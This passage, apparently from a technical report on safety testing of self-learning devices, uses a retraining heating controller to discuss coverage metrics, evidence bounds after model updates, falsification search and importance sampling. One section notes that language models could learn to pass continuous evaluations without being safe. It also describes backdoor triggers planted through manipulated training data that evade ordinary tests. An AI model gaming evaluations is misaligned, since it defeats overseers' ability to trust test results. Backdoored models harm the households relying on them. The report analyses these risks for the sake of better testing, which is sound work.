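| 90° | 17% | 6,848 | 21% | 9% |

Uncovered images were consistently harder, so coverage can help testers find difficult cases, but it was much weaker as a sign of safety. At 90 degrees, more than two-thirds of the images were covered, and the network still misread 79% of them.

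The result also depended on the direction of the comparison. As rotation increased from 0 to 90 degrees, the share of upright pairs missing from the rotated images rose from 0 to 28%, in step with the fall in accuracy. The share of rotated pairs missing from the upright images, which a maker would use to detect unfamiliar conditions, stayed between 5% and 10% at every angle with no clear trend. The link with accuracy disappeared when the researchers left out the map, because the other variables hardly change when a digit turns. A tester therefore has to include a variable that reflects the change before knowing what the change will be.

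In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, Cody and Freeman (2023) looked for a more general way to choose the variables. They first tested whether coverage differed between correctly and incorrectly classified examples, using six public datasets, three types of classifier and values of $t$ from 2 to 4. It usually did, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the dataset. They then used metric learning, which transforms the data so that examples of different classes lie further apart, and measured coverage on the transformed variables. The best of three metric learning methods increased the difference in 10 of 18 comparisons and at least matched the original variables in 15. On a dataset of rice grains, it reduced the difference at every $t$.

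These results are hard to turn into a field test because the transformations used the correct labels of all the data, including the test examples, and a maker would not have those labels for readings from customers' homes. The size of each group also affects the measure. An accurate classifier makes few errors, and a small group of errors will lack many of the training data's combinations because it is small. This could explain part of the reported difference and why the difference grew with accuracy.

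Coverage may be more useful for choosing training data. Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, used combinations of up to six variables to decide which examples people should label next. Their best coverage-based method, which also used the model's uncertainty, came first in six trials, while the best existing method came first in seven.

Some researchers instead count combinations of activity inside the network. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes DeepCT, a tool that records which combinations of artificial neurons the tests have activated and creates new inputs to fill the gaps. The number of combinations rises quickly with the size of the model. If each neuron counts only as on or off, a layer of 1,000 neurons has about 2 million two-way combinations and 1.3 billion three-way ones. Li and colleagues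 objected in 2019 that most combinations never occur with natural inputs, and that neuron coverage did not correlate with errors in their experiments. Cody and colleagues present their digit results as a rebuttal, but those results concern image features rather than neuron activity, so they do not show that neuron coverage works.

### Why a covering array gives the wrong failure rate

A covering array gives rare combinations about as much weight as common ones. That helps testers find faults, but it distorts any estimate of how often the system fails in use. Wiesbrock and Großmann demonstrated this with a system that detects objects in photographs. They selected test images to cover two-way, three-way and four-way combinations of labels for people, vehicles, outdoor objects and accessories, and compared the results with random samples of the same size. The system's accuracy on the combinatorial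 sets differed from its accuracy on the random samples, and the sets became less representative as the combination size $t$ increased.

A second experiment used photographs of pedestrians and a classifier with a stated accuracy of about 95.5%. Test sets that gave every combination equal weight produced a noticeably different figure. Matching how often each label occurred brought the result closer, and modelling which labels tend to occur together brought it closer still. As with statistical testing, the tester therefore needs the operational profile. Once that is known, the tester can correct the estimate by weighting each class:

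$$\text{failure rate} = \sum_i \varphi_i\,\mu_i,$$

where $\varphi_i$ is how often inputs from class $i$ occur in use and $\mu_i$ is the failure rate within the class.

Testing a learned model requires $\mu_i$ because, unlike ordinary software, the model may produce different results for two inputs from the same class. Wiesbrock and Großmann therefore revise the uniformity hypothesis to require only the same probability of failure throughout a class, so one test per class is no longer enough. They calculate that checking a claimed failure rate of 5% to within half a percentage point takes 9,326 tests per class, even with a one-in-five chance of each kind of wrong conclusion. Dividing each of the controller's ten ranges into three classes gives 59,049 combined classes, which would need about 550 million tests at that rate. They recommend allocating tests according to how common each class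 is and how much its results vary, which greatly reduces the total.

### The argument that most inputs are redundant

The enormous counts may exaggerate the problem if nearby inputs give similar outputs. Suppose a controller's output changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in its readings, and a test passes with a margin $m$. Every input within a distance $m/L$ must also pass, because the output cannot change by more than the margin. This is a precise form of the smoothness assumption that the National Academies describe.

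However, smoothness alone does not remove the problem. If each sensor's range has length 1 and each test covers a distance of 0.05 in every direction, ten tests span one sensor's range, but ten independent sensors require $10^{10}$ tests.

The count falls much further if the inputs have low effective dimension, so that a few underlying quantities determine them all. Suppose the weather, the heat stored in the house and the household's activity determine all ten readings. If each of these three quantities has ten levels and can move by at most one level between sets of readings, there are at most $10^3 \times 27^5$, or about 14 billion, sequences of six sets. At 1,000 sequences a second, the computer would finish them in 166 days, compared with $3 \times 10^{49}$ years for the full set of sequences.

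In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) provide some evidence that a model's behaviour under complicated conditions can be predicted from its behaviour under simpler ones. They tested four image models and one text model on inputs altered by combinations of changes such as blur, brightness and zoom. With three types of change, each absent or at one of five strengths, there are 216 combinations, of which 91 involve no more than two changes and 125 involve all three.

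If the changes acted independently, their effects would multiply, so a model that is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under three separate changes would be right 50.4% of the time under all three. Since real changes often interact, Arif and colleagues trained a second model on the results of tests with up to two changes and used it to predict the rest. Its estimates of average accuracy over groups of tests were generally off by no more than 7 percentage points, including for combinations of four changes. The largest error, about 11 points, came in a group containing only strong three-way combinations. The method needed 60–80% fewer runs of the tested model than testing everything.

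This supports redundancy for average accuracy, but an error of several percentage points is far too large for a safety claim of one dangerous failure per million hours. In the Qwen results, average accuracy barely fell under combined changes, yet over a quarter of the questions had a combination that made the model fail. Arif and colleagues warn that their predictions can go wrong when three or more changes interact in ways that pairs do not reveal, and they suggest running some three-way tests to check. Their method does not apply to attacks that adjust an input in whatever direction most increases the model's error, because such changes have no natural scale of strength.

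Neighbouring tests can also differ more than expected. One Qwen model passed some questions whenever the photograph and the wording both had their strongest changes, but failed them under other combinations. It failed more than half of those questions when the photograph had the strongest change and the wording had the second strongest. The weaker wording edit could affect different letters, so it did not necessarily produce a milder version of the same input.

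The assumption of low effective dimension is least reliable when something breaks. In normal use, the outdoor temperature and the temperature of the water returning to the boiler vary together predictably. A stuck outdoor sensor breaks that relationship and produces combinations of readings that the three underlying quantities could never produce. A tester who excluded such combinations as impossible would also exclude the faulty-sensor case. Using smoothness to justify a safety claim requires a trustworthy value for $L$, which has to come from mathematical proof because a finite sample of tests cannot provide it.

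### Devices that affect each other through the room

Even a complete test of one device misses how nearby devices affect it. Devices in a home can influence each other through heat, light, motion or sound without exchanging any data. Ozmen, Li and colleagues give the example of an attacker who turns on a heater to trigger an app that opens the windows above a certain temperature. Both devices do what their owners asked, and checking messages would not reveal the problem because the devices exchange none. This could also happen without an attacker if the heating controller warmed the room past the window app's threshold. The open window would then cool the room, and the controller would turn the burner up.

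Ding and Hu (2018), in *On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control*, found that 185 official apps for Samsung's SmartThings platform could form 162 hidden chains of interaction through their physical surroundings. They judged 37 of these chains highly risky. The count covers chains that could occur if a household installed the relevant apps, not incidents observed in homes.

The count is probably too low for a real home. Chi, Zeng and Du point out that earlier work on these interactions considered only automation apps and left out voice commands, phone apps that control devices directly, and manual operation. Many homes also use several platforms, each of which tracks the state of only some devices and may issue commands that conflict with another's.

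Combinatorial testing could also help here. If households choose ten products from a catalogue of 200, there are about $2 \times 10^{16}$ possible homes. Each home contains 45 pairs of products, so covering all 19,900 pairs would take at least 443 test homes. But whether a heater triggers a window app also depends on the room's size, its insulation and the distance between the heater and the thermometer. No single company makes or tests the whole combination. A controller that retrains every night would also adapt to the open windows. If the household later removed the window app, the controller's model would describe a draughtier house than the real one.

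## Theory on what happens to test results when the system changes

The company ran its tests before the model adapted to the open windows, so the company needs to know how much of the earlier evidence still applies to the adapted model.

### What a test result is evidence of

Systems engineers describe a device as a transformation of inputs into outputs. A tester infers from the outputs in a test that the device will apply the same transformation in use. This inference relies on behaviour preservation, meaning that the device gives the same outputs for the same inputs throughout its working life. Apart from wear, an ordinary device changes only when someone redesigns, reconfigures or repairs it, so engineers know when to test again. A device that learns in operation changes its own transformation, with no redesign or repair to prompt a new test.

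Prototypes and simulations lose their value as evidence in the same way. A simulation built from the controller's factory parameters no longer represents a controller that has been retraining for a year. If the simulation also learns, testers need further evidence that it learns as the real controller does.

Testing can change a device that learns. If learning stays on during a test with simulated frosts, the device trains on them. Engineers can often avoid this by testing a saved copy and then deleting it. Reusing the same tests is also a problem, because a model that trains on the test cases can learn to handle them without improving elsewhere. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) raises this concern about language models, which could learn to pass continuous evaluations rather than to be safe.

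Repeating a test weakens it, even if no model trains on the test data. A model that fails on 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of passing 100 random tests. If a company retrains the model after each failure and allows up to ten independent attempts, there is a 99% chance that a version will eventually pass, even if every version still fails on 1% of inputs.

One objection is that a learning controller is still a fixed program. Random choices aside, it gives the same output whenever it starts with the same parameters and receives the same complete history. The company could therefore test the learning program instead of any one model. Demougeot, Trouilhet and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-Based Testing of Online Learning Programs*, express the requirement as

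$$\text{for every } D \text{ in the scope:}\quad P_1(D) \Rightarrow P_2(M_D).$$

If a sequence of training data $D$ has property $P_1$, the model $M_D$ that the program builds from it must have property $P_2$. In the paper's example, a user prefers to book meeting rooms by voice but accepts text while the voice component is temporarily unavailable. When the voice component returns, the program should offer it again. Testing this requires training a model on such a sequence before checking the result.

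This makes testing possible again, but the scope for the heating controller includes every possible history of readings. The company must also decide which properties to check.

### How far the error rate could have risen

A model that has changed only slightly will usually behave much as before, so the old tests still count for something. Let $h_0$ be the tested model and $h_1$ the current one. Let $P_0$ be the joint distribution of inputs and correct outputs during testing, and $P_1$ the distribution now. Then

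$$P_1(h_1 \text{ wrong}) \le P_0(h_0 \text{ wrong}) + P_0(h_1 \ne h_0) + \mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1).$$

The last term is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event $A$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1) = \sup_A |P_0(A) - P_1(A)|.$$

The proof starts with inputs from the old conditions. If the new model is wrong on one of them, either the old model was wrong too or the two models disagree. The new model's error rate under the old conditions is therefore at most the old model's error rate plus the rate at which the two models disagree. Moving to the new conditions can raise the probability of any event, including a wrong output, by at most the total variation distance between the old and new conditions.

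Suppose testing supports a claim of at most one wrong decision in a million, and conditions stay the same. One night's learning then changes the controller's decision on 1 input in 10,000. The new bound is 0.000001 + 0.0001, or 101 wrong decisions in a million, so the claim is about a hundred times weaker. If the company knows only how many decisions changed, it has to allow for every change being a new mistake, even though some may be corrections and the new model may be better.

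The company can measure disagreement without a test oracle by running both models on recorded inputs. By the rule for failure-free trials, 3 million independent comparisons with no disagreement would support the claim that the models disagree on fewer than one in a million inputs. At 1,000 comparisons a second, that takes 50 minutes. However, retraining may change almost every output slightly, so the company would have to count only differences that matter for safety.

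Recorded inputs also become unreliable once the models disagree, because different decisions lead to different readings. The controller makes 12 decisions an hour. If the models disagree on 1 input in 10,000, the chance that they diverge within an hour of starting from the same state can be as high as 12 in 10,000.

Small changes can also add up. If each night's model disagrees with the previous one on 1 in 10,000 of the original test inputs, disagreement with the tested model could reach 3.65% after a year. Testers therefore need to compare each new model with the tested one rather than with the previous night's. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring models to stay within a measurable distance of their evaluated state and re-evaluating any that drift too far. For a one-in-a-million claim, the permitted distance would have to be very small.

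### When conditions change too

The total variation term can be much larger than the disagreement term. If frosty hours made up 1% of the test period and 3% of this winter, the total variation distance is at least 0.02, which makes the bound at least 20,000 times the original one-in-a-million figure. The distance between January and July is close to 1, so the bound gives almost no information.

This term comes from research on domain adaptation, which studies how a model trained in one setting performs in another. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) sets out the standard bounds. A survey, *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), notes that total variation tends to be very large and is hard to estimate from a finite sample.

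The bound is loose partly because it allows the model's errors to fall on any inputs that are more common under the new conditions. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) calls it over-pessimistic because a given type of model may be able to make errors only in certain patterns. Ben-David and colleagues therefore also developed a distance that compares the two settings only on sets of inputs where two models of the permitted type could disagree.

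Testers still have to estimate any such distance from data. If an event occurs in half of all readings, estimating its probability with a standard error of one in a million takes 250 billion independent readings. The company's 100,000 controllers would need almost 24 years to collect that many, and conditions would change in the meantime.

The total variation term in the formula above also covers changes in the correct output, such as those caused by new loft insulation. Another version of the bound gives these changes a separate term, which *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) describes as practical only when each input has one definite correct answer. There is no such answer when households want different temperatures under the same conditions.

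### One product, 100,000 models

Nightly retraining leaves each model with at most 24 hours of evidence, but combining evidence from all the homes can support some claims. If all 100,000 homes run for a day without a dangerous failure, the company has 2.4 million hours of evidence. This is enough to claim with 95% confidence that the average rate is below one dangerous failure per 800,000 hours. The models can differ, as long as failures in different homes are independent.

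But the average failure rate can be low even when one home's model is dangerous. The same data are consistent with 99,999 models that never fail and one that fails every eight hours on average. Each home's failure rate would equal the average if all the models were identical, but a household cannot rely on the average once the models have diverged.

In *Safety Beyond Verification*, Srivastava and Fainekos similarly conclude that checking one system that has adapted to its users would take an infeasible amount of engineering work, and that the results would not easily transfer to other units of the same product. They suggest assessing only what has changed since the last check, but say such methods need much more work before they are practical.

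### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Under standard statistical methods, any change to a system invalidates the old evidence. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider this too strict, because small changes only rarely make a system much less reliable, so the old record remains relevant. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) note in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that engineers have long used the records of older products this way, typically for purely mechanical or hardware systems.

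Conservative Bayesian inference, which gives the lowest confidence consistent with an assessor's stated beliefs, can carry evidence from an old version A to a new version B. The assessor states a confidence $\gamma$ that B's failure probability is no higher than A's. As before, $\theta$ is the confidence that A meets the safety goal $\varepsilon$, $p$ is the bound to be demonstrated, and $p_l$ is the lowest achievable failure rate. After $n_A$ and $n_B$ miles without a fatal event, Zhao and colleagues show that the lowest justifiable confidence in B is

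$$\frac{G}{G + (1-\theta)(1-p)^{n_A+n_B} + (1-\gamma)(1-p_l)^{n_A}(1-p)^{n_B}},$$

where $G = (\gamma+\theta-1)(1-\varepsilon)^{n_A+n_B}$ and $\gamma+\theta>1$. The three terms in the denominator represent the possibilities that both versions meet the goal, that both are unacceptable, and that A is nearly perfect but B is unacceptable.

In their example, version A has driven 69 million miles without a death. Given 90% prior confidence that it meets the goal, this is enough to show parity with human drivers at 95% confidence. Putting 95% into the formula gives the 95% row below.

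| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles B must drive without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 95% | 73 million |
| 80% | More than 170 million |

A 1% doubt about the update adds 19 million miles to what B needs. At 80% confidence, B needs more miles than A did, despite A's good record. This is partly because the assessor had strong direct grounds for believing that A met the goal, but has only a weaker belief that B is probably no worse than A.

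A very long failure-free record for version A can eventually reduce confidence in version B. The record rules out both versions being bad, but not A being excellent and B unacceptable. In three examples with 95% confidence in improvement, Salako and colleagues found that A's record was most useful at 460 to 529 million failure-free trials.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove this effect with a stronger assumption called unconditional improvement. The assessor must have confidence $\gamma$ that B is no worse than A whatever A's true failure rate is. As A's clean record grows without limit, the lowest justifiable confidence in B approaches

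$$\frac{\gamma(1-\varepsilon)^{n_B}}{\gamma(1-\varepsilon)^{n_B} + (1-\gamma)(1-p)^{n_B}}.$$

If B has not yet run, this equals $\gamma$. So even with an unlimited record for A, the assessor cannot justify more confidence in an untested B than in the update itself.

### Does nightly learning count as an improvement?

The clearest case of unconditional improvement is adding an independent safety monitor that can only prevent dangerous actions. The system with the monitor, B, then fails only in situations where the original system, A, would also have failed. Removing a known defect can also qualify, although some repairs introduce new faults. Using generally better development methods does not qualify, because a good method can still produce an unusually bad system.

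Nightly learning does not fit the clear cases, because retraining may reduce the average error in room temperature while making the controller worse on rare freezing nights. The company could estimate $\gamma$ from how often past updates made the controller more dangerous. But if the failure rate is around one per million hours, detecting whether a single update raised it would take millions of hours.

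A long series of updates also requires more confidence in each one. Suppose each nightly update has an independent 1% chance of making the controller worse. The chance that none does is 74% after 30 nights and under 3% after a year. For a 95% chance of a year without a harmful update, the risk per update could be no more than about one in 7,000. Later updates might undo earlier damage, but the company would need evidence of that too.

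Retraining can make dangerous failures more frequent even if the safety monitor stays the same. Suppose the monitor's cut-off fails on one in 10,000 of the occasions when it is needed. If retraining increases how often it is needed from once a year to once a day, dangerous failures become 365 times as frequent.

The case for relying on earlier test results is stronger when conditions become easier and the model stays the same. If a controller fails more often in hard frosts and was tested mainly in them, it should fail less often in mild weather, provided its failure rate within each type of weather stays constant. Retraining can change those rates, which removes the basis for this argument.

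### How new learning overwrites old skills

Forgetting is one way an update can make a model worse. Suppose a simple controller has one parameter $w$ and sets the burner to $w$ times the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. In winter, the house needs 80% power at a difference of 20 °C, so $w=4$. In spring, sunshine provides some of the heat and the house needs only 10% at a difference of 5 °C, so retraining on spring data gives $w=2$. When the difference returns to 20 °C at the next frost, the controller sets the burner to 40%, but the house needs 80%. Retraining fitted the spring data perfectly but overwrote the winter setting because both seasons used the same parameter.

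Even in larger models, different tasks share many parameters. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a language model's safety training is stored in the same parameters as its other abilities, so later learning could overwrite it.

Designers can limit forgetting by penalising changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. They can also use replay, which mixes stored examples into the new training data, but small devices have little memory for storing them. If a controller takes a set of readings every five minutes and keeps a random 1,000 of the year's 105,120 sets, there is about an 80% chance that none comes from a particular two-hour emergency. Replay therefore preserves what the system learned about common conditions better than what it learned about rare ones, unless someone deliberately keeps the rare examples.

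### When a device shapes its own training data

A device's actions affect the data it learns from next. Demougeot and colleagues studied a program that assembles applications from the software components available around a user. The user can accept, change or reject each combination the program proposes, and the program learns from the response. If it stops proposing a useful combination, the user has fewer chances to show that they still want it. Such programs sometimes try an option other than their current best guess, which provides evidence about more options but makes test results harder to interpret.

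A heating controller could create a similar loop. Suppose it heats the spare room less because the household rarely uses it. People then use the colder room even less, so the next retraining reduces the heat again. If heat and use both fall by a tenth each night, they more than halve in a week. Each model can predict the next day's use accurately because its decisions helped cause that use.

This undermines checks that use only recorded data. $P_h$ is the distribution of readings when model $h$ controls the house. Replacing $h_0$ with $h_1$ changes the distribution from $P_{h_0}$ to $P_{h_1}$, even if the weather and the household's preferences stay the same. Old recordings cannot show how people would have used a warmer room. To find out, the company would have to heat the room or rely on a simulation of the household.

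### When an attacker chooses the data

An overall failure rate weights inputs by how often they occur naturally, so a failure that occurs under one extremely rare pattern of sensor readings barely affects the rate. If the pattern occurs naturally once in a trillion hours, 3 million hours of testing will almost certainly miss it. But an attacker who can imitate the sensor readings can produce the pattern at any time.

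An attacker can also exploit learning in operation by influencing the training data to create a weakness that the tested model did not have. In a backdoor attack, the altered model behaves normally until a chosen pattern, called a trigger, appears. Ordinary tests can pass indefinitely because the trigger is not part of the natural operational profile. The error bound may be pessimistic for changes in the weather, but an attacker can concentrate inputs where the model fails.

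Alfous and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems*, argue that manipulated sensor readings are hard to distinguish from natural drift. Replay can make this worse by retraining the model on the manipulated examples at every update. When devices share what they learn, the weakness may also spread between homes. Their comparison of learning methods is qualitative, so it does not show how often such attacks would succeed.

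Past failure rates cannot settle that question either, because attackers can change their methods in response to defences. A fixed 85 °C cut-off with its own sensor would avoid this route of attack, since it does not learn from the data.

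## Experiments that compare ways of testing

The strongest case for better testing is that testers can copy the attacker's method and concentrate tests where the model is likely to fail. The earlier figures for required mileage and t-way coverage apply to tests drawn at random or fixed in advance. A search program uses each result to choose the next test, so it can move towards the few dangerous inputs and skip most of the controller's $10^{60}$ possible sequences. It needs only the system's inputs and outputs, so it works on neural networks of any size, and a company can rerun it on every new version. Testers can also oversample rare conditions and then correct the results mathematically to estimate how often failures happen in use. If these methods were reliable, huge input spaces and rare failures would matter much less.

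### Turning a requirement into a score

Falsification is a search for an input that makes a system violate its specification. A tester writes the requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how quantities change over time. $G_{[a,b]}$ means "at every moment between $a$ and $b$ time units from now", and $F_{[a,b]}$ means "at some moment in that interval". A program then scores each simulated run by how close it came to a violation.

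Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the usual scoring rules. If a temperature must be at least 16 °C, its score at any moment is the temperature minus 16. An "every moment" requirement takes the lowest score in its interval, and a "some moment" requirement takes the highest:

$$\rho(G_{[a,b]}\varphi,t)=\min_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t'),\qquad \rho(F_{[a,b]}\varphi,t)=\max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t').$$

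Researchers call the score $\rho$ "robustness". It is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it did not.

Suppose someone opens a window, and the heating company requires the room to recover quickly. At every moment in the first 20 minutes, the room must reach 16 °C at some point in the following 30 minutes:

$$G_{[0,20]}\,F_{[0,30]}\,(T\ge 16).$$

| Minutes after the window opens | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
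|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run, room temperature in °C | 17.0 | 15.5 | 15.0 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.0 |
| Second run, with colder air outside | 17.0 | 15.5 | 14.6 | 15.2 | 15.9 | 16.5 |

In the first run, the highest readings in the half hours starting at minutes 0, 10 and 20 are 17.0, 16.4 and 17.0. They exceed the limit of 16.0 by 1.0, 0.4 and 1.0, and the score is the smallest of these margins, 0.4. The search program then lowers the outdoor temperature and simulates the room again. The margins are now 1.0, −0.1 and 0.5, so the score is −0.1, which means the program has found a violation. If the first run had returned only a pass, the result would not have guided the search toward colder air.

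The method works less well when small changes to the input leave the score the same, because the search then has no direction to follow. This may happen when a requirement concerns a gear or an on/off valve. A search can also settle on an input that scores lower than its neighbours but is still safe, and miss a violation elsewhere.

### Searches on systems with neural controllers

Song, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, compared four search methods on nine simulated industrial systems, including cruise control, a wind turbine and a chemical reactor. Each system came with a conventional controller, and the researchers trained neural networks to replace it. Most controllers stayed within their hard safety limits in 100 random simulations each. The researchers then ran each search method 30 times per controller, with up to 300 simulations per run.

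The searches found failures that the random simulations missed. For one neural network that kept a car in its lane, every method found a violation in at least 28 of its 30 runs, after an average of 7 to 33 simulations. But success depended heavily on matching the method to the controller, as the results for an engine's fuel control show.

| Runs out of 30 that found a violation | Conventional controller | Neural controller (PPO) | Neural controller (A2C) | Neural controller (DDPG) |
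|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelder–Mead search | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| CMA-ES | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Simulated annealing | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SOAR | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The letters in brackets are the names of training methods. Two of the searches found violations only in the conventional controller, and the other two found them only in neural controllers. For one neural cruise controller, only 2 of 120 runs found a violation.

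Song and colleagues concluded that existing falsification methods are not effective enough for AI controllers. The stronger evidence for this is that every method missed some failures that other methods found. Controllers in which no method found a failure are weak evidence, because they may meet the requirement.

Researchers have since developed searches that explore more widely. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* describes FalsifyAI, which uses a record of the network's internal activity over time to choose starting points, then searches near each one for inputs with lower scores. Another method trains a decision tree to predict the score and looks for violations where the predicted score is lowest. In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), this method found violations in 33 of 37 test problems.

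The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares such tools on shared problems. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which eight tools took part. The simulated systems included a car's transmission, a pacemaker, and neural networks controlling a steam condenser and a levitating magnet. The rules called for ten runs per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per run. The organisers named no winner because each tool did well on some problems and badly on others, and some tools did not attempt them all.

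A search can greatly outperform random testing, as in tests of the requirement that a car not exceed a speed of 120 within 20 seconds. Ten runs of random testing, up to 15,000 simulations in all, found no violation. GLLMPro, a tool that uses a large language model to propose inputs, found one in the first simulation of all ten runs. The car exceeds the limit at full throttle without braking, but a random generator rarely keeps the throttle high long enough.

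Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues studied the same idea on 21 competition requirements, using gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. After each simulation, they gave the model the score, the output readings and the moment when the system came closest to a violation. Their method came first or joint first on 14 requirements when compared with the 2025 competition entrants, even though the researchers limited it to 100 simulations per run.

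Much of the advantage came from information about what the inputs meant. On the speed requirement, an even smaller model needed about 25 simulations when the inputs were only numbered, but 1.4 when the researchers named the throttle, brake and speed and stated the requirement. The approach did poorly on three of the four requirements for neural controllers. For one requirement on the levitating magnet, it found a violation in one run out of ten, while random testing found one in all ten runs, after an average of 39 simulations. Larger models generally did better, so current ones may close some of this gap. But it is easier for a language model to predict that full throttle makes a car go fast than to predict which sequence of ordinary readings will make a neural network fail.

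### Estimating how often rare failures happen

Finding a failure does not show how often it will happen in use. As with covering arrays, a deliberately altered mix of test conditions distorts the estimate. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes a technique for rare events, called importance sampling, that corrects for this. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of situation $x$ in real use, $q(x)$ its probability in the tests, and $I(x)$ equal 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not. Then

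$$\text{failure rate}\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,I(x_i).$$

The ratio $p/q$ reduces the weight of situations that the testers made more common than they really are.

Suppose a freezing night with a faulty outdoor sensor occurs once in 10,000 nights, and the heating company simulates 1,000 nights, half of them with these conditions. The controller fails on 10 of those 500 nights and on none of the other 500. Each failure has a weight of $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$, so the estimated rate is $10\times0.0002/1{,}000$, or two failures per million nights. Random testing would need about 500,000 simulated nights to produce one failure.

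The other 500 nights, which were ordinary, provide weaker evidence. A single failure on one of them would have a weight of about 2 and make the estimate a thousand times higher. By the $3/p$ rule, 500 nights without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the controller fails on fewer than 0.6% of ordinary nights. Importance sampling therefore saves a lot of testing for failures in conditions testers already suspected, but very little for failures elsewhere.

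The company still needs the operational profile, $p(x)$. If freezing nights with a faulty sensor are ten times as common as estimated, the same test results imply ten times as many failures.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to self-driving cars in simulated traffic. At each critical moment, the program identifies the nearby vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more common. It then multiplies the ratios $p/q$ from all time steps to get the drive's weight.

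The resulting crash rate applies to real roads only if the simulated drivers behave like real ones and cause each type of crash about as often. Ordinary driving data contains too few crashes to calibrate these frequencies directly. The researchers therefore make simulated drivers sometimes overlook nearby vehicles, and adjust the probabilities of these errors until the mix of crashes matches accident statistics. They assume that a small change in an error's probability changes the crash rate proportionally. This holds only near the current probabilities, so they repeat the adjustment.

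The estimate that Liu and colleagues describe as unbiased is unbiased only for the simulated traffic. Their program also uses human driving behaviour as a stand-in for the self-driving car when it predicts which situations are dangerous. If the car fails in a situation that human drivers find easy, its predictions give no basis for making that situation more common. This matters because, according to a study they cite, over 90% of self-driving car crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

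Experiments on commercial software show that targeted testing can find crashes far more often than random testing. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a self-driving truck's planning software as another vehicle cut in front of it. They added errors to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 simulations. Adaptive stress testing, which trains a program to choose errors that are both likely and dangerous, caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 simulations. A method based on a diffusion model, which learns to generate errors like the most dangerous ones found so far, did so in 3.1%.

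Random testing produced no collisions in 2,000 simulations, which implies a collision rate below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. Adaptive stress testing therefore produced collisions at least 600 times as often as random testing, and the diffusion method at least 20 times as often, not counting the 1,000 simulations each had used for training. However, adaptive stress testing relied on errors that were much less likely under the assumed distribution. In four of the diffusion method's nine collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. Warner and colleagues attributed the other five to the planner.

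These gains are in finding failures and do not show how often the truck would crash on the road. Estimating that would require a realistic distribution of sensor errors, which is expensive to measure. Warner and colleagues instead assumed errors that follow a bell curve and grow with distance, as an upper limit on what the truck's sensors should produce. They argue that any sensor meeting this limit should be at least as safe as estimated in simulation. But real errors can be skewed, and a sensor that errs in the same direction for several seconds could meet a limit on typical error size and still produce a pattern that is almost impossible under the assumed distribution.

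### Differences between the simulator and the device

A failure in a simulator may not occur on the real device, and the real device may have failures that the simulator cannot reproduce. In *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, Rueß (2022) warns that learning systems may behave unexpectedly when they move from a virtual setting to the physical world. He also objects to the term "digital twin" because it implies an exact match that no model can provide.

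*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) compared simulated crashes with crashes on a test track. Researchers tested a car running the open-source driving software Autoware at the Mcity test facility, repeating the route and conditions of their simulations. Over several laps, they saw a variety of crashes consistent with the simulated ones, which suggests that the simulated crashes were not just artefacts of the simulator. But a few laps cannot confirm a crash rate, and repeating conditions known to cause crashes does not show whether situations that were safe in simulation are also safe on the track.

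The same simulated test can give different results on different computers. In the 2026 competition, Khandait and colleagues reran the inputs that the tools had reported as violations and could not confirm all of them. Some results could not be reproduced because the organisers' computer had a different configuration. One tool had checked the system's output only at intervals, so it missed what happened in between. In another case, the throttle was just below its permitted limit, but exporting the number to a file rounded it up to the limit, so the checking program rejected a valid test. A maker should therefore store the exact input, software version and settings with every failure, and rerun it before changing the product.

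A device can also fail when each of its parts seems to work. Wotawa (2021), in *On the Use of Available Testing Methods for Verification & Validation*, notes that faults often come from interactions that nobody tested. He describes an experiment on an automatic emergency braking system in which 319 combinations of traffic conditions produced 9 crashes and 30 other critical situations. In one crash, the vehicle ahead braked and a pedestrian crossed safely from the left, but the system missed a second pedestrian coming from the right. Conversely, a wrong output from the model may do no harm if another part of the system detects the problem and responds.

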